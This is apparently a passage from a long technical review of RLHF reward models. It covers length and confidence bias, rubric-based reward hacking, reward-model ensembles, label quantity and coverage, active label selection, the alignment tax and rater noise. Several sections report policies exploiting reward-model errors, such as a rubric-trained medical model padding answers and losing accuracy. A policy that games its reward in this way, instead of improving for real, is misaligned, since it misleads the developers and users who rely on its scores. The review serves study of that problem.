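Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty on length, using four random seeds for each setting. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, also fell, from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy and confidence stayed at their starting levels in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes. The team's explanation is that hedging adds words, so a policy penalized for length drops it, and reward models tend to score the lack of hedging as confidence.

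A standard test of the corrected reward model may not detect this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward model can improve one starting policy and damage another, even though its results on a fixed test set are identical in both cases. They recommend optimising against the reward model, using best-of-n or a short training run, and then measuring several features of the outputs, including length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published remedies they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without causing another.

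Extra labels can help if they are of a different kind. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) adds pairs of equally good responses, labelled as ties. If the two responses differ in length, the tie trains the reward model not to reward length. Carefully chosen ties reduced reliance on spurious features as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones.

### Rubrics

A rubric replaces the single overall judgement with a list of criteria, which a language model checks one by one. This makes the reward easier to inspect, but a response still gets no reward for meeting a criterion that is missing from the list.

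Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions this way, using a strong model to check the rubrics. Three leading AI models then compared its answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but scored almost three points lower for conciseness on a seven-point scale and nearly one point lower for factual correctness.

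The rubrics help explain the reversal. About 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. The judges were AI models, so human raters might disagree less sharply, and the team trained only one run per setting.

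*Rubric Dropout* (2026) monitors training by having a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses. This catches criteria that the training judge wrongly marks as satisfied, but a stronger judge using the same incomplete rubric will still miss what the rubric omits.

### Several reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that this almost always worked better than using a single model. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed, prevented overoptimisation under best-of-n. With PPO, preventing it also required a small KL penalty.

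Averaging reward models works when they make different mistakes. If $n$ reward models share an error $b$ and each adds an independent error with standard deviation $s$, their average still has the error $b$, plus noise of size $s/\sqrt{n}$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the best policy for the *average* reward, which includes any bias that all the models share.

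*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models with separate pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but some forms of reward hacking survived in both because every member made similar errors. Ten reward models trained on labels that favour long answers will all favour long answers, and their agreement may make the score look more trustworthy than it is.

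## When has the reward model learned from too little feedback?

Training a reward model on too few labels produces errors that change from one sample of labels to the next. Suppose a language model's outputs vary in 20 ways that nobody cares about, such as whether an answer opens with a greeting. Each of these features appears in half of the outputs, independently of the others, and all the outputs are equally good, so every label is a coin toss. The reward model would give each feature a weight of zero if it had unlimited labels, but with $N$ labels it gives each one a random weight with a standard error of about $\sqrt{8/N}$ points.

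A different sample would give different weights, and over many samples the errors average zero. But the policy trains against only one reward model. It learns to include the features whose weights happen to be positive and to drop the others, so all 20 errors end up raising its score:

| Training labels | Typical error per feature | Rise in reward score | Predicted win rate | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
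| 200 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 82% | 50% |
| 800 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 69% | 50% |
| 3,200 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 60% | 50% |

Collecting four times as many labels halves the false gain. If the 20 features had reflected a bias the labellers shared, the extra labels would not have changed the false gain.

### Which outputs the labels cover

A comparison helps the reward model learn the value of a feature only if one output has the feature and the other doesn't. Suppose a feature appears in one of every 1,000 outputs from the original model. Among 5,000 comparisons of those outputs, only about ten pairs will differ in it. Even if people are indifferent to the feature, the outputs with it have about a one in six chance of winning at least seven of those ten comparisons. The reward model will then tend to overrate the feature.

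Training can make such a feature common. Once half of the policy's outputs have it, 20 comparisons of those outputs contain about ten informative pairs, as many as the 5,000 did. So even many labels on the original model's outputs can give the reward model too little information about the outputs it scores later. Researchers call this change in outputs *distribution shift*.

New labels can also miss the problem if every output of the current policy has the same flaw, because labellers comparing those outputs can't choose one without it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* compared summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the people who wrote the original posts.

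### A task with a known reward

Ziegler and colleagues first tested how many labels they needed on a task where they knew the true reward. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and defined the reward as its log odds that a text was positive. A simulated labeller always chose the continuation with the highest reward. They then trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue excerpts from books, using either the true reward or a reward model fitted to a limited number of the simulated choices.

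With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the policy earned nearly as much true reward as one trained directly on the classifier. Both fell well short of the best possible policy, whose reward the team could estimate because they knew the true reward function. Longer training largely closed that gap, so at 60,000 choices the optimiser limited the policy more than the reward model did.

The simulated labeller was perfectly consistent, but people are not. When two of the team's hired labellers each chose the most positive of four continuations, they agreed only 38% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random.

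### Style and summaries

Real labellers nevertheless taught a style with far fewer labels. Ziegler and colleagues asked them to choose either the happiest or the most vividly descriptive continuation, and trained a 774-million-parameter model on their choices. With 5,000 labels, the policy beat the original model at least 86% of the time on both tasks. Going to 20,000 labels added almost nothing, as the first two rows show:

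| Task | Labels | Wins for the policy with more labels |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 20,000 against 5,000 | 52% |
| Vivid description | 20,000 against 5,000 | 53% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 against 30,000 | 40% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 against 15,000 | 79% |
| News summaries | 60,000 against 30,000 | 62% |
| News summaries | 60,000 against 15,000 | 47% |

With 1,024 prompts per row, sampling error is only about 1.5 points, so the extra 15,000 labels did not greatly improve style, at least in these training runs. Results got worse below 5,000 labels, though the team still considered 2,500 enough for a positive tone.

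People needed fewer labels than the simulated labeller, but the tests measured different things. The simulation tracked how much the true reward increased, while the human experiments recorded only which output people preferred and used a larger model. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style needs little data because a pretrained model can already recognise sentiment from very few examples. The labels then mainly have to identify which of the features the model already represents is the one people want.

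A good summary has to be accurate, complete and readable on its own, and labellers must trade off these qualities. Learning these trade-offs plausibly takes more labels, but the summarisation rows are too erratic to show how many. Ziegler and colleagues report significant returns up to 60,000 labels on both datasets, judging by ROUGE, a word-overlap metric. Their scores support this on Reddit, but on news the policy with 15,000 labels has the highest average of the three.

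A developer can't tell from the label count alone whether a reward model is short of data, because 5,000 labels can be ample for one task while 60,000 can leave the answer unclear for another. Ziegler and colleagues blamed the quality of their summarisation labels more than the quantity.

### Labels collected before or during training

Ziegler and colleagues compared two summarisation policies, one with labels collected before training and one with labels collected during it. Each had 60,000 labels. For the second policy, the team refitted the reward model 19 times during training. Collection was fastest early on, with three quarters of the labels after the initial batch scheduled by the halfway point.

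The 71% win rate given earlier for that policy comes from the paper's introduction, while the results table gives 64% for Reddit and 65% for news. Any of these figures shows a clear preference, and the other policy's summaries were often inaccurate. Both policies were trained with the same number of labels, so the obvious explanation is that the preferred policy's labels covered more relevant outputs. But each win rate compares a single pair of training runs, and the team warns that the corresponding gap in ROUGE could be largely noise.

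Collecting labels during training also made quality harder to control. The reward model could already have been trained on some of a careless worker's choices by the time the labelling company identified that worker. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches, which meant collecting labels, freezing the reward model, training the policy, and then labelling the new policy's outputs. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used this method and refitted the reward model on all the labels collected so far.

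### Why pairs should share an opening

Labels on the same prompt are worth more than labels on unrelated texts. Suppose the score of a text is the sum of a part $c$ that depends on its opening and a part $q$ that depends on the continuation. The difference between two texts is

$$(c_1 - c_2) + (q_1 - q_2).$$

If the openings are identical, the first bracket is zero and the choice depends only on the continuations. If they differ, a strong preference for one opening can decide the choice. When one opening scores three points higher and the continuations are equally good, the labeller picks the text with the better opening about 95% of the time. Because that choice is nearly certain beforehand, the comparison carries only about 18% as much information about the continuations as one with even odds. This figure assumes the reward model already knows how good the openings are. Usually it must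 learn that from the same labels, which leaves even less information about the continuations.

Learning how good different prompts are is also wasted effort for a model that answers prompts, because it doesn't choose them and can't use that knowledge to improve its answers. Branwen's music model wrote whole tunes, so it did need to learn which openings he liked, but his 7,429 hand-rated pairs didn't separate his opinion of an opening from his opinion of the rest of the tune.

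Asking for the best of four outputs, as Ziegler and colleagues did, also saves effort because the labeller reads the prompt only once. But a choice between two answers that differ by one harmless word provides almost no information. The most useful pair shares a prompt but differs in a way that makes the reward model's prediction uncertain.

### How much do more labels help?

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained reward models of several sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons. Each doubling of the labels raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Eight times as many labels would therefore add only a little over three points. However, accuracy on ordinary outputs is weak evidence of accuracy on the rare outputs that training makes common.

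Gao and colleagues measured how the amount of feedback affects optimisation, using labels simulated by their gold reward model. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the labels barely better than chance, and optimising against them raised the gold score very little. More labels led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation only above that threshold. Larger reward models generally improved faster with more data. They did not need much less data to pass the threshold, though the team notes that other internal results contradicted this.

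They also checked whether the small datasets had given the network too few training steps. Going through the same labels four times instead of once didn't change the gold score, while using four times as many labels improved it substantially, so reusing old labels doesn't replace collecting new ones.

The threshold of 2,000 comes from that experiment, which used a broad mixture of instructions. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) starts from far fewer labels. It trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, and uses it to label more pairs automatically. Policies trained on these labels started to improve once the probe had been trained on about 100 examples. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, training with a probe built from 500 labels worked better than training directly on 500 or 1,000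 of the original labels, but worse than training on 2,500. The probe therefore reduced the number of original labels needed for the same result by roughly half to four fifths.

#### A formula for the peak

How far a policy can safely be optimised should depend on how much its reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for an idealised case in which quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$ and varies independently between responses. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true quality cannot exceed

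$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of many draws from a bell curve rises only very slowly with their number. Once $K$ exceeds that term, further optimisation has nothing left to gain from the labels. Ten times as many labels would justify up to about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, which in best-of-n means roughly ten times as many samples.

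The limit doesn't strictly apply to real reward models, because they generalise to responses that nobody has labelled, which the idealised case rules out. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the shape of the curve by fitting reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, all labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The peak gain closely followed a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward model, a line in $\log M$ fitted nearly as well, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted badly. The pattern persisted when the team added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

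On this curve, doubling the labels from 5,000 to 10,000 brings only about a ninth of the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 labels. A developer who doubles the labels and sees no clear change in the ratings may therefore still have too few.

The experiment did not separate the effect of more labels from the effect of more prompts. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, and the team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, so the reward model trained on 600 labels had seen only two prompts. Six hundred labels spread over 600 prompts might have done much better. The team also trained no policies, and used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses.

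### Relabelling in rounds

If distribution shift is the problem, labels on the new policy's outputs should help even when their number stays the same. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, they collected preferences between the latest policy's outputs on 1,000 instructions, fitted a new reward model and trained a policy against it. The models were small: the policy had 410 million parameters and the reward model had 70 or 160 million. The preferences came from a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of human labellers.

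In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. This was true even when the reward model used only the latest round's labels. There were no more of these than in the first round, so coverage alone made a large difference. Pooling the labels from all four rounds worked even better.

Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in all of them. Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice, because a policy that had already overoptimised often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. A developer who adds labels but continues training an overoptimised policy could therefore see no improvement and wrongly conclude that a shortage of labels was not the problem.

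### Choosing which outputs to label

Many comparisons are nearly useless, so developers can try to label only the informative ones. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a method for selecting pairs, with a guarantee on how many labels it needs for a particular problem. Its selections improved reward model accuracy and best-of-n results over earlier methods.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured a more than tenfold saving in feedback. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and updated both the policy and the reward model after every 64 choices between responses. Their reward model has 100 additional small networks that make separate predictions. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the system requests a choice between the two on which those predictions vary most. If a prompt asks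 for the sentiment of a comment, for example, the system would pair "positive" with "Neutral" rather than with another way of saying positive.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000 labels of the original model's outputs. Choosing pairs well accounted for only part of this tenfold reduction. Continuous updating with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than ordinary RLHF, though it needed a change to the training rule to stop the policy from collapsing. Asghari and colleagues expect a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but this extrapolates the ordinary method's curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as they tested. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated all the human choices and judged the final win rates. The result is therefore strong evidence that a system can learn one consistent judge's preferences from far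 fewer labels, but people who disagree and tire may be harder to learn from.

In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) look for conflicts between the reward model and the original language model. They rescale the reward scores and the log probabilities of several responses to the same prompt, then request labels where the two differ most. Typically, these are responses that the original model rarely writes but the reward model scores highly, and optimisation will make them common. This method would have picked out output C in the earlier three-output example.

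In Liu and colleagues' helpfulness experiment, training on the uncorrected reward model gave a gold score of −2.3. Correcting the reward model with randomly chosen responses raised the score to 1.0, while using the same number of conflicting responses raised it to 3.4. Reward models and GPT-4o stood in for humans in providing all the feedback. Liu and colleagues don't estimate how many labels choosing conflicting responses would save. They stress that a stricter threshold for conflict gave better results with fewer labels. But the random selections also improved as they shrank to match, so something other than the choice of responses must explain part of that trend.

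In a third approach, an AI model labels everything first and people then correct its labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, fit a reward model to the AI's labels and look for pairs where the reward model disagrees with those labels. They automatically reverse the labels with the strongest disagreement and send the next group to people. After several rounds on HH-RLHF and a set of Reddit summaries, the labels were about as accurate as full human annotation, with 6 to 7% as many human labels.

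Both were existing datasets with a reference label for every pair, so the experiment measures how many labels the method has to consult. The saving in working time could be smaller, because people are left with the difficult pairs. The method also depends on the AI labeller's mistakes being inconsistent. If the labeller always prefers answers with emojis, the reward model will learn that preference and agree with the faulty labels. The method will then treat those pairs as easy and send hardly any of them to a person.

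## When does an alignment tax cancel the gain?

Even with plenty of labels and an accurate reward model, training can improve one quality and damage another. Language-model researchers have called this damage an "alignment tax" since at least 2021, when *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues) discussed a common worry that aligned models might be weaker than unaligned ones.

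"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" tests the effect of a prompt rather than RLHF. Askell and colleagues put 14 example conversations with a helpful assistant before each test question and checked whether models of different sizes got worse at other tasks. On two Python coding tests, small models did worse with the conversations, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, models of all sizes lost a little accuracy, though changing the test's format mattered much more. The small models can't have forgotten how to code, because a prompt doesn't change any weights. Askell and colleagues think the prompt confused them.

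Researchers have since used the term for several losses. Most mean lower benchmark scores, and *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) also counts lost fluency. In that study of Hausa, models trained with DPO refused harmful requests accurately, but Gemini, the judge, rated 94–95% of their responses to such requests as low quality. The untuned model did about as badly, so DPO may have failed to teach fluency rather than destroyed it. A third possible loss is less varied output, which researchers usually call diversity collapse. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts the effort of implementing a safety method.

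*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that these studies measure different things. This matters because a loss they measure can lower a win rate only if raters can see it in the outputs they compare.

### Overwriting earlier skills

A network stores all its skills in the same weights, so an update that raises the reward can also change how the model performs an unrelated task. Suppose a model has only two weights. The gradient of the reward is (1, 0.5), and the gradient of the model's error on an older skill is (0, 1). A step of 0.1 times the reward's gradient raises the reward by about $0.1 \times (1^2 + 0.5^2) = 0.125$ and the error by $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. If the training prompts never require the older skill, the reward doesn't penalize this increase in error.

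*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* proposes removing the harmful part of each step. In the example, the remaining step is (0.1, 0), which still raises the reward by 0.10 but does not change the error. The calculation is exact only for very small steps, so some damage can still build up over a long run.

Researchers call this kind of loss *catastrophic forgetting*. Reinforcement learning seems to cause less of it than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task and tested them on others. Supervised fine-tuning often caused large losses on the other tasks, while reinforcement learning improved the target task with hardly any loss on the others. They attribute this difference to reinforcement learning's use of training answers generated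 by the current policy. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their tests.

Those runs rewarded answers that passed an automatic check for correctness. A policy trained against a learned reward model can keep raising its score by exploiting that model's errors, so it may drift further from the original model. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that this drift, measured as KL divergence on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. If that holds for RLHF, heavy optimisation should increase forgetting as well as overoptimisation.

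### Concentrating on a few kinds of answer

Training can also reduce variety without making any single answer worse. Suppose a reference model writes in two styles equally often, and people prefer style A to style B 52.5% of the time. An accurate reward model scores A 0.1 points higher than B. With $\beta = 0.02$, the KL penalty that Branwen used, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.1/0.02} = e^5$, or about 148, so it uses style A more than 99% of the time.

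This hardly changes the ratings. Half the time the reference model also writes in style A, and the two tie on style. The rest of the time the policy wins 52.5% of comparisons, so its overall win rate is about 51%. Detecting that gain would take more than 12,000 comparisons, so most evaluations would miss it, even though the policy has given up almost all its variety to get it. The loss of variety doesn't lower the win rate, because a rater who sees one answer from each model can't tell that the policy always writes the same way.

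### How large must a loss be to cancel a gain?

Suppose training makes a model's answers clearer, which raises ratings by 0.5 points, but less accurate, which lowers them by 0.5 points. Raters would then prefer the trained model to the original 50% of the time. They would prefer it 62% of the time if they judged only clarity, and 38% if they judged only accuracy. A reward model that detects clarity but not accuracy also predicts 62%, so its score rises while overall ratings stay flat.

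Forgetting may instead ruin a small share of the answers. If the policy wins a fraction $p_1$ of comparisons on most prompts but only $p_2$ on a share $s$ of them, its overall win rate is

$$(1-s)\,p_1 + s\,p_2.$$

A policy that wins 55% of comparisons on 90% of prompts and 5% on the other 10% has an overall win rate of exactly 50%. Larger gains are harder to cancel. If the policy wins 60% of comparisons on most prompts, it would have to lose every comparison on the remaining sixth before its overall win rate fell to 50%.

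A large loss on a benchmark may therefore have almost no effect on ratings if people rarely ask for that kind of task.

### Benchmark losses in InstructGPT

The best-known measurements come from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT. They tested the 175-billion-parameter version against GPT-3, the model from which they had made it. These scores are for prompts that included a few worked examples:

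| Task | GPT-3 | After PPO | After PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, passage questions that need reasoning | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The *pretraining mix* in the last column is a remedy for forgetting. For each training episode, the team added eight examples from GPT-3's original training data and trained the policy to keep that text likely. The quantity that training pushes up becomes

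$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big],$$

where $R$ is the usual penalised reward, $z$ is a piece of ordinary text and $\gamma$ was 27.8. The mix fully repaired SQuADv2 and HellaSwag in this test, and most of the damage to DROP and translation.

A stronger KL penalty worked less well. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty to 100 times its usual value and measured drift from GPT-3 itself. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still didn't fully recover, and the reward fell considerably. The scores probably didn't recover because the penalty applies only to the policy's answers to training prompts, so the policy can stay close to GPT-3 on those and still change elsewhere. This suggests a limit to the rule in *RL's Razor*, since a small divergence on the training task didn't protect these other skills.

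Some of the damage probably came before reinforcement learning. On DROP without worked examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, and a model trained only on human-written demonstrations scored 15.8. The score after PPO was 13.1, or 15.2 with pretraining data mixed in. If a developer compares the policy with a reference model trained on demonstrations, both models share most of that loss, so it can't explain a flat win rate. SQuADv2 with worked examples is different, because the demonstration-trained model still scored 65.9.

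In the smallest model, the mix itself cancelled PPO's gain on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. PPO alone raised the share of true answers from 31% to 55%, but with the mix the share was 30%. At 175 billion parameters, the mix lowered the share much less, from 76% to 71%.

Restoring the models' benchmark scores barely changed how labellers rated them. If the lost skills had been holding ratings down, the ratings should have risen. Ouyang and colleagues' data on customer requests help explain why they didn't. Questions about a supplied text made up only 2.6% of requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A policy that lost every comparison on those questions but won 60% of the rest would still win 58% overall.

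### Can alignment training improve a model's abilities?

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) asks whether RLHF compromises the abilities of large models and answers with "an almost-categorical no". On average across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and language, RLHF hurt small models severely, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt had no worked examples and stayed level when it did. RLHF also improved the programming of models already trained on code. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models forget less during fine-tuning.

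The results with worked examples suggest a more modest reading. Examples show a base model what kind of answer the test requires, so if the advantage of RLHF disappears when they are present, training may mainly have taught the model to interpret the request. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) offers similar evidence from Olmo 3, an openly documented family of language models. On school maths problems, the base model was right 56% of the time and the fully trained reasoning model 93%. But when each model had 16 attempts, both solved at least 94% of the problems. Training had made the model more reliable at a skill it already had. Raters usually see only one attempt, so for them that is still a real improvement.

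A model's size only partly explains how much it loses. On SQuADv2 with worked examples, PPO lowered the score of Ouyang and colleagues' largest model by 18 points and that of their smallest by 11. A small model can also improve. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports results for a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model trained with DPO on different preference datasets. The model improved on all nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and common sense when trained on one general dataset, but got worse on five of them when trained on a dataset about code. The choice of data can evidently matter as much as size.

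*From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025) found no tax on mathematics in models already trained to reason. Preference training on ordinary conversations raised their average over six maths benchmarks by up to 4.0 points.

### Better win rates, worse instruction following

An alignment tax can be severe and still leave preference ratings higher than before. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) trained the same starting model with PPO against several rewards. They had GPT-4 judge each resulting model's answers to 805 general requests against a fixed opponent's. They also measured how closely the models' answers matched reference answers on SuperNI, a collection of language tasks with instructions.

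| Reward | Win rate | Relevant sentences | SuperNI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 23.2% | 88.2% | 34.9 |
| UltraRM, a learned reward model | 34.1% | 85.1% | 28.8 |
| StarlingRM, a larger learned reward model | 44.0% | 87.3% | 17.3 |
| Length only | 24.1% | 64.5% | 7.4 |
| Length, with a penalty for repetition | 41.6% | 81.3% | 13.1 |
| Different rules for open and closed questions | 37.2% | 86.4% | 34.9 |

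With StarlingRM, the win rate nearly doubled while the SuperNI score halved. GPT-4, which judged the win rate, never saw the SuperNI answers, so it could not penalise the drop. Verbosity may explain part of the drop, since a long answer matches a short reference poorly even when it contains the right words. GPT-4 also tends to favour long answers, so people might have given these models lower win rates.

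The model rewarded only for length is the closest example of a gain cancelled by a loss. Its answers grew much longer, but its win rate rose by less than one point, which is within sampling error for 805 prompts. Over a third of its sentences were off topic. Adding a penalty for repetition raised the win rate to 41.6%, so the judge apparently valued longer answers once they were less repetitive.

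### Measurements on recent models

Most developers release only the finished model, which makes it hard to tell which stage of training caused a loss. *Olmo 3* (2025) is an exception. It gives scores for a 32-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark | Supervised | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
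| MATH, competition mathematics | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| MMLU, academic knowledge | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA, factual questions | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, chat judged by a language model | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO raised 18 of the 20 scores in the full set, so the gains from preference training far outweighed the alignment tax here. The last stage then improved mathematics again but reversed more than a third of the gain in chat. This shows that a modern training stage can improve what it targets while making answers less preferred. It doesn't show that optimising a learned preference reward has this effect, because the last stage relied heavily on automatically checkable answers.

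The Olmo 3 team also found a way to limit such losses. When they trained a smaller model only to follow precise formatting instructions, its chat score fell as its instruction score rose. Training on a mixture of tasks, with a language model judging the chat answers, raised the instruction score about as much and kept the chat score high. The mixture gave lower reward scores in training than the single-task runs but equal or better results on separate tests, so the training reward was not a reliable way to choose between them.

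#### Recent measurements of variety

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety by having each model generate 16 answers to each prompt and comparing the answers' meanings. Across 15 tasks, the finished Olmo 3 models kept only 34–38% of the base model's variety. In the reasoning version, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% and DPO another 4%. In the ordinary chat version, supervised fine-tuning removed 38% and DPO another 23%.

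Other studies also find that much of the narrowing happens before preference training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that outputs are already strikingly similar after supervised fine-tuning. But *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which measured how many plausible continuations are available to a model as it writes stories, found that the larger effect came from supervised fine-tuning in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model and from DPO in a 13-billion-parameter one. When the reference model has already lost most of its variety, further narrowing can explain less of a difference between that model and the policy.

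Lost variety isn't always a loss of quality. On one programming test, Karouzos and colleagues found that less than 10% of the reduction in variety remained when they counted only correct answers, so training had mostly removed different ways of being wrong. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the reduction remained.

In creative writing, the finished models wrote 16 stories per prompt, but these fell into only about 2.6 distinct kinds, compared with 6.9 for the base model. A language-model judge still preferred their stories more than 97% of the time. Versions trained by reinforcement learning alone, without any reward for writing, kept all the variety and won about half of their comparisons. People who read many stories might care more about the sameness than a judge that compares two at a time.

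### Is the tax only a wrong reward?

If raters notice a loss of ability that the reward model doesn't measure, the reward is incomplete and more labels of the same kind wouldn't fix it, so the alignment tax is a case of wrong reward. Kim and Seo's experiment supports this view because it changed only the reward and kept the same starting model and training method. When the reward used separate rules for open and closed questions, the win rate still rose by 14 points and the SuperNI score didn't fall.

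The InstructGPT results suggest that a model can lose a skill even when its reward model is accurate. Ouyang and colleagues recovered performance on SQuADv2 without changing the reward model. Performance could have dropped even if the reward model had judged every answer correctly, because few training prompts resembled that test, and a reward can't protect a skill if training never produces an answer that uses it.

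The same failure can involve both an alignment tax and a wrong reward. Suppose a reward model can judge the tone of medical answers but not their facts, and training makes the policy forget drug doses it used to know. The reward is incomplete because the score doesn't fall as the doses become wrong. But the forgetting comes from changing the weights, so best-of-n with the same reward model, which leaves the weights unchanged, wouldn't cause it. Best-of-n could still choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, but that selection error would come from the reward model alone.

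An alignment tax is most useful as a separate explanation when the evaluation covers kinds of requests that were missing from the training prompts. Many projects draw their training and evaluation prompts from the same source. In that case, the reward model was scoring the same kind of answer throughout training, so a better reward should have prevented much of any visible loss. None of these experiments shows a tax holding human ratings flat, and several show large losses alongside higher human preference.

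Branwen's music model generated only tunes, so his ratings couldn't have reflected the loss of other skills. Lost variety is a more plausible alignment tax in his case. He heard 210 tunes from the tuned model in the blind test, enough for one listener to tire of a pattern that would sound fine once. His reward model scored each tune separately, so it couldn't penalise a tune for resembling the one before.

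## Can the human ratings themselves mislead?

A flat win rate is evidence that a model hasn't improved only if the raters would have recognised an improvement. Ziegler and colleagues checked how often people agreed on which of four outputs was best. Five hired labellers had each answered the same questions, and two of the researchers then answered a sample of 100. Random choices would match 25% of the time.

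| Who chose | Positive tone | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% | 38% |

(The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labellers. The table here follows the appendix, which has the full breakdown.)

The labellers seem to have shared a standard for summaries that the researchers didn't, because carelessness alone doesn't explain how rarely the two groups agreed. Suppose everyone can recognise the same best output, but each person pays attention only a fraction $c$ of the time and otherwise picks at random. Two people then agree with probability $\tfrac14 + \tfrac34 c_1 c_2$. On summaries, the first two rows give $c = 0.69$ for researchers and 0.53 for labellers, so a researcher and a labeller should agree 52% of the time. They agreed 38% of the time, with a margin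 of about five points. On tone, the same calculation predicts 47%, close to the actual 44%.

### Random disagreement

Suppose raters give the opposite of their real preference in a random fraction $f$ of comparisons. A true win rate $p$ then appears as

$$p_{\text{obs}} = 0.5 + (1-2f)(p-0.5).$$

If 20% of votes are randomly reversed ($f$ = 20%), a true win rate of 60% appears as 56%, and detecting the improvement takes about 540 comparisons instead of 196. Even a million ratings would still give 56%. But random reversals can't turn a gain into a loss unless they affect more than half of the votes.

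A reversal rate of 20% is realistic. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If reversals in the two sessions are independent and occur at rate $f$, the sessions agree with probability $(1-f)^2 + f^2$, so 68% agreement implies that $f$ is 20%. With so few comparisons, $f$ could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 31%. The estimate may also be slightly high, because a switch to "about the same" counted as disagreement.

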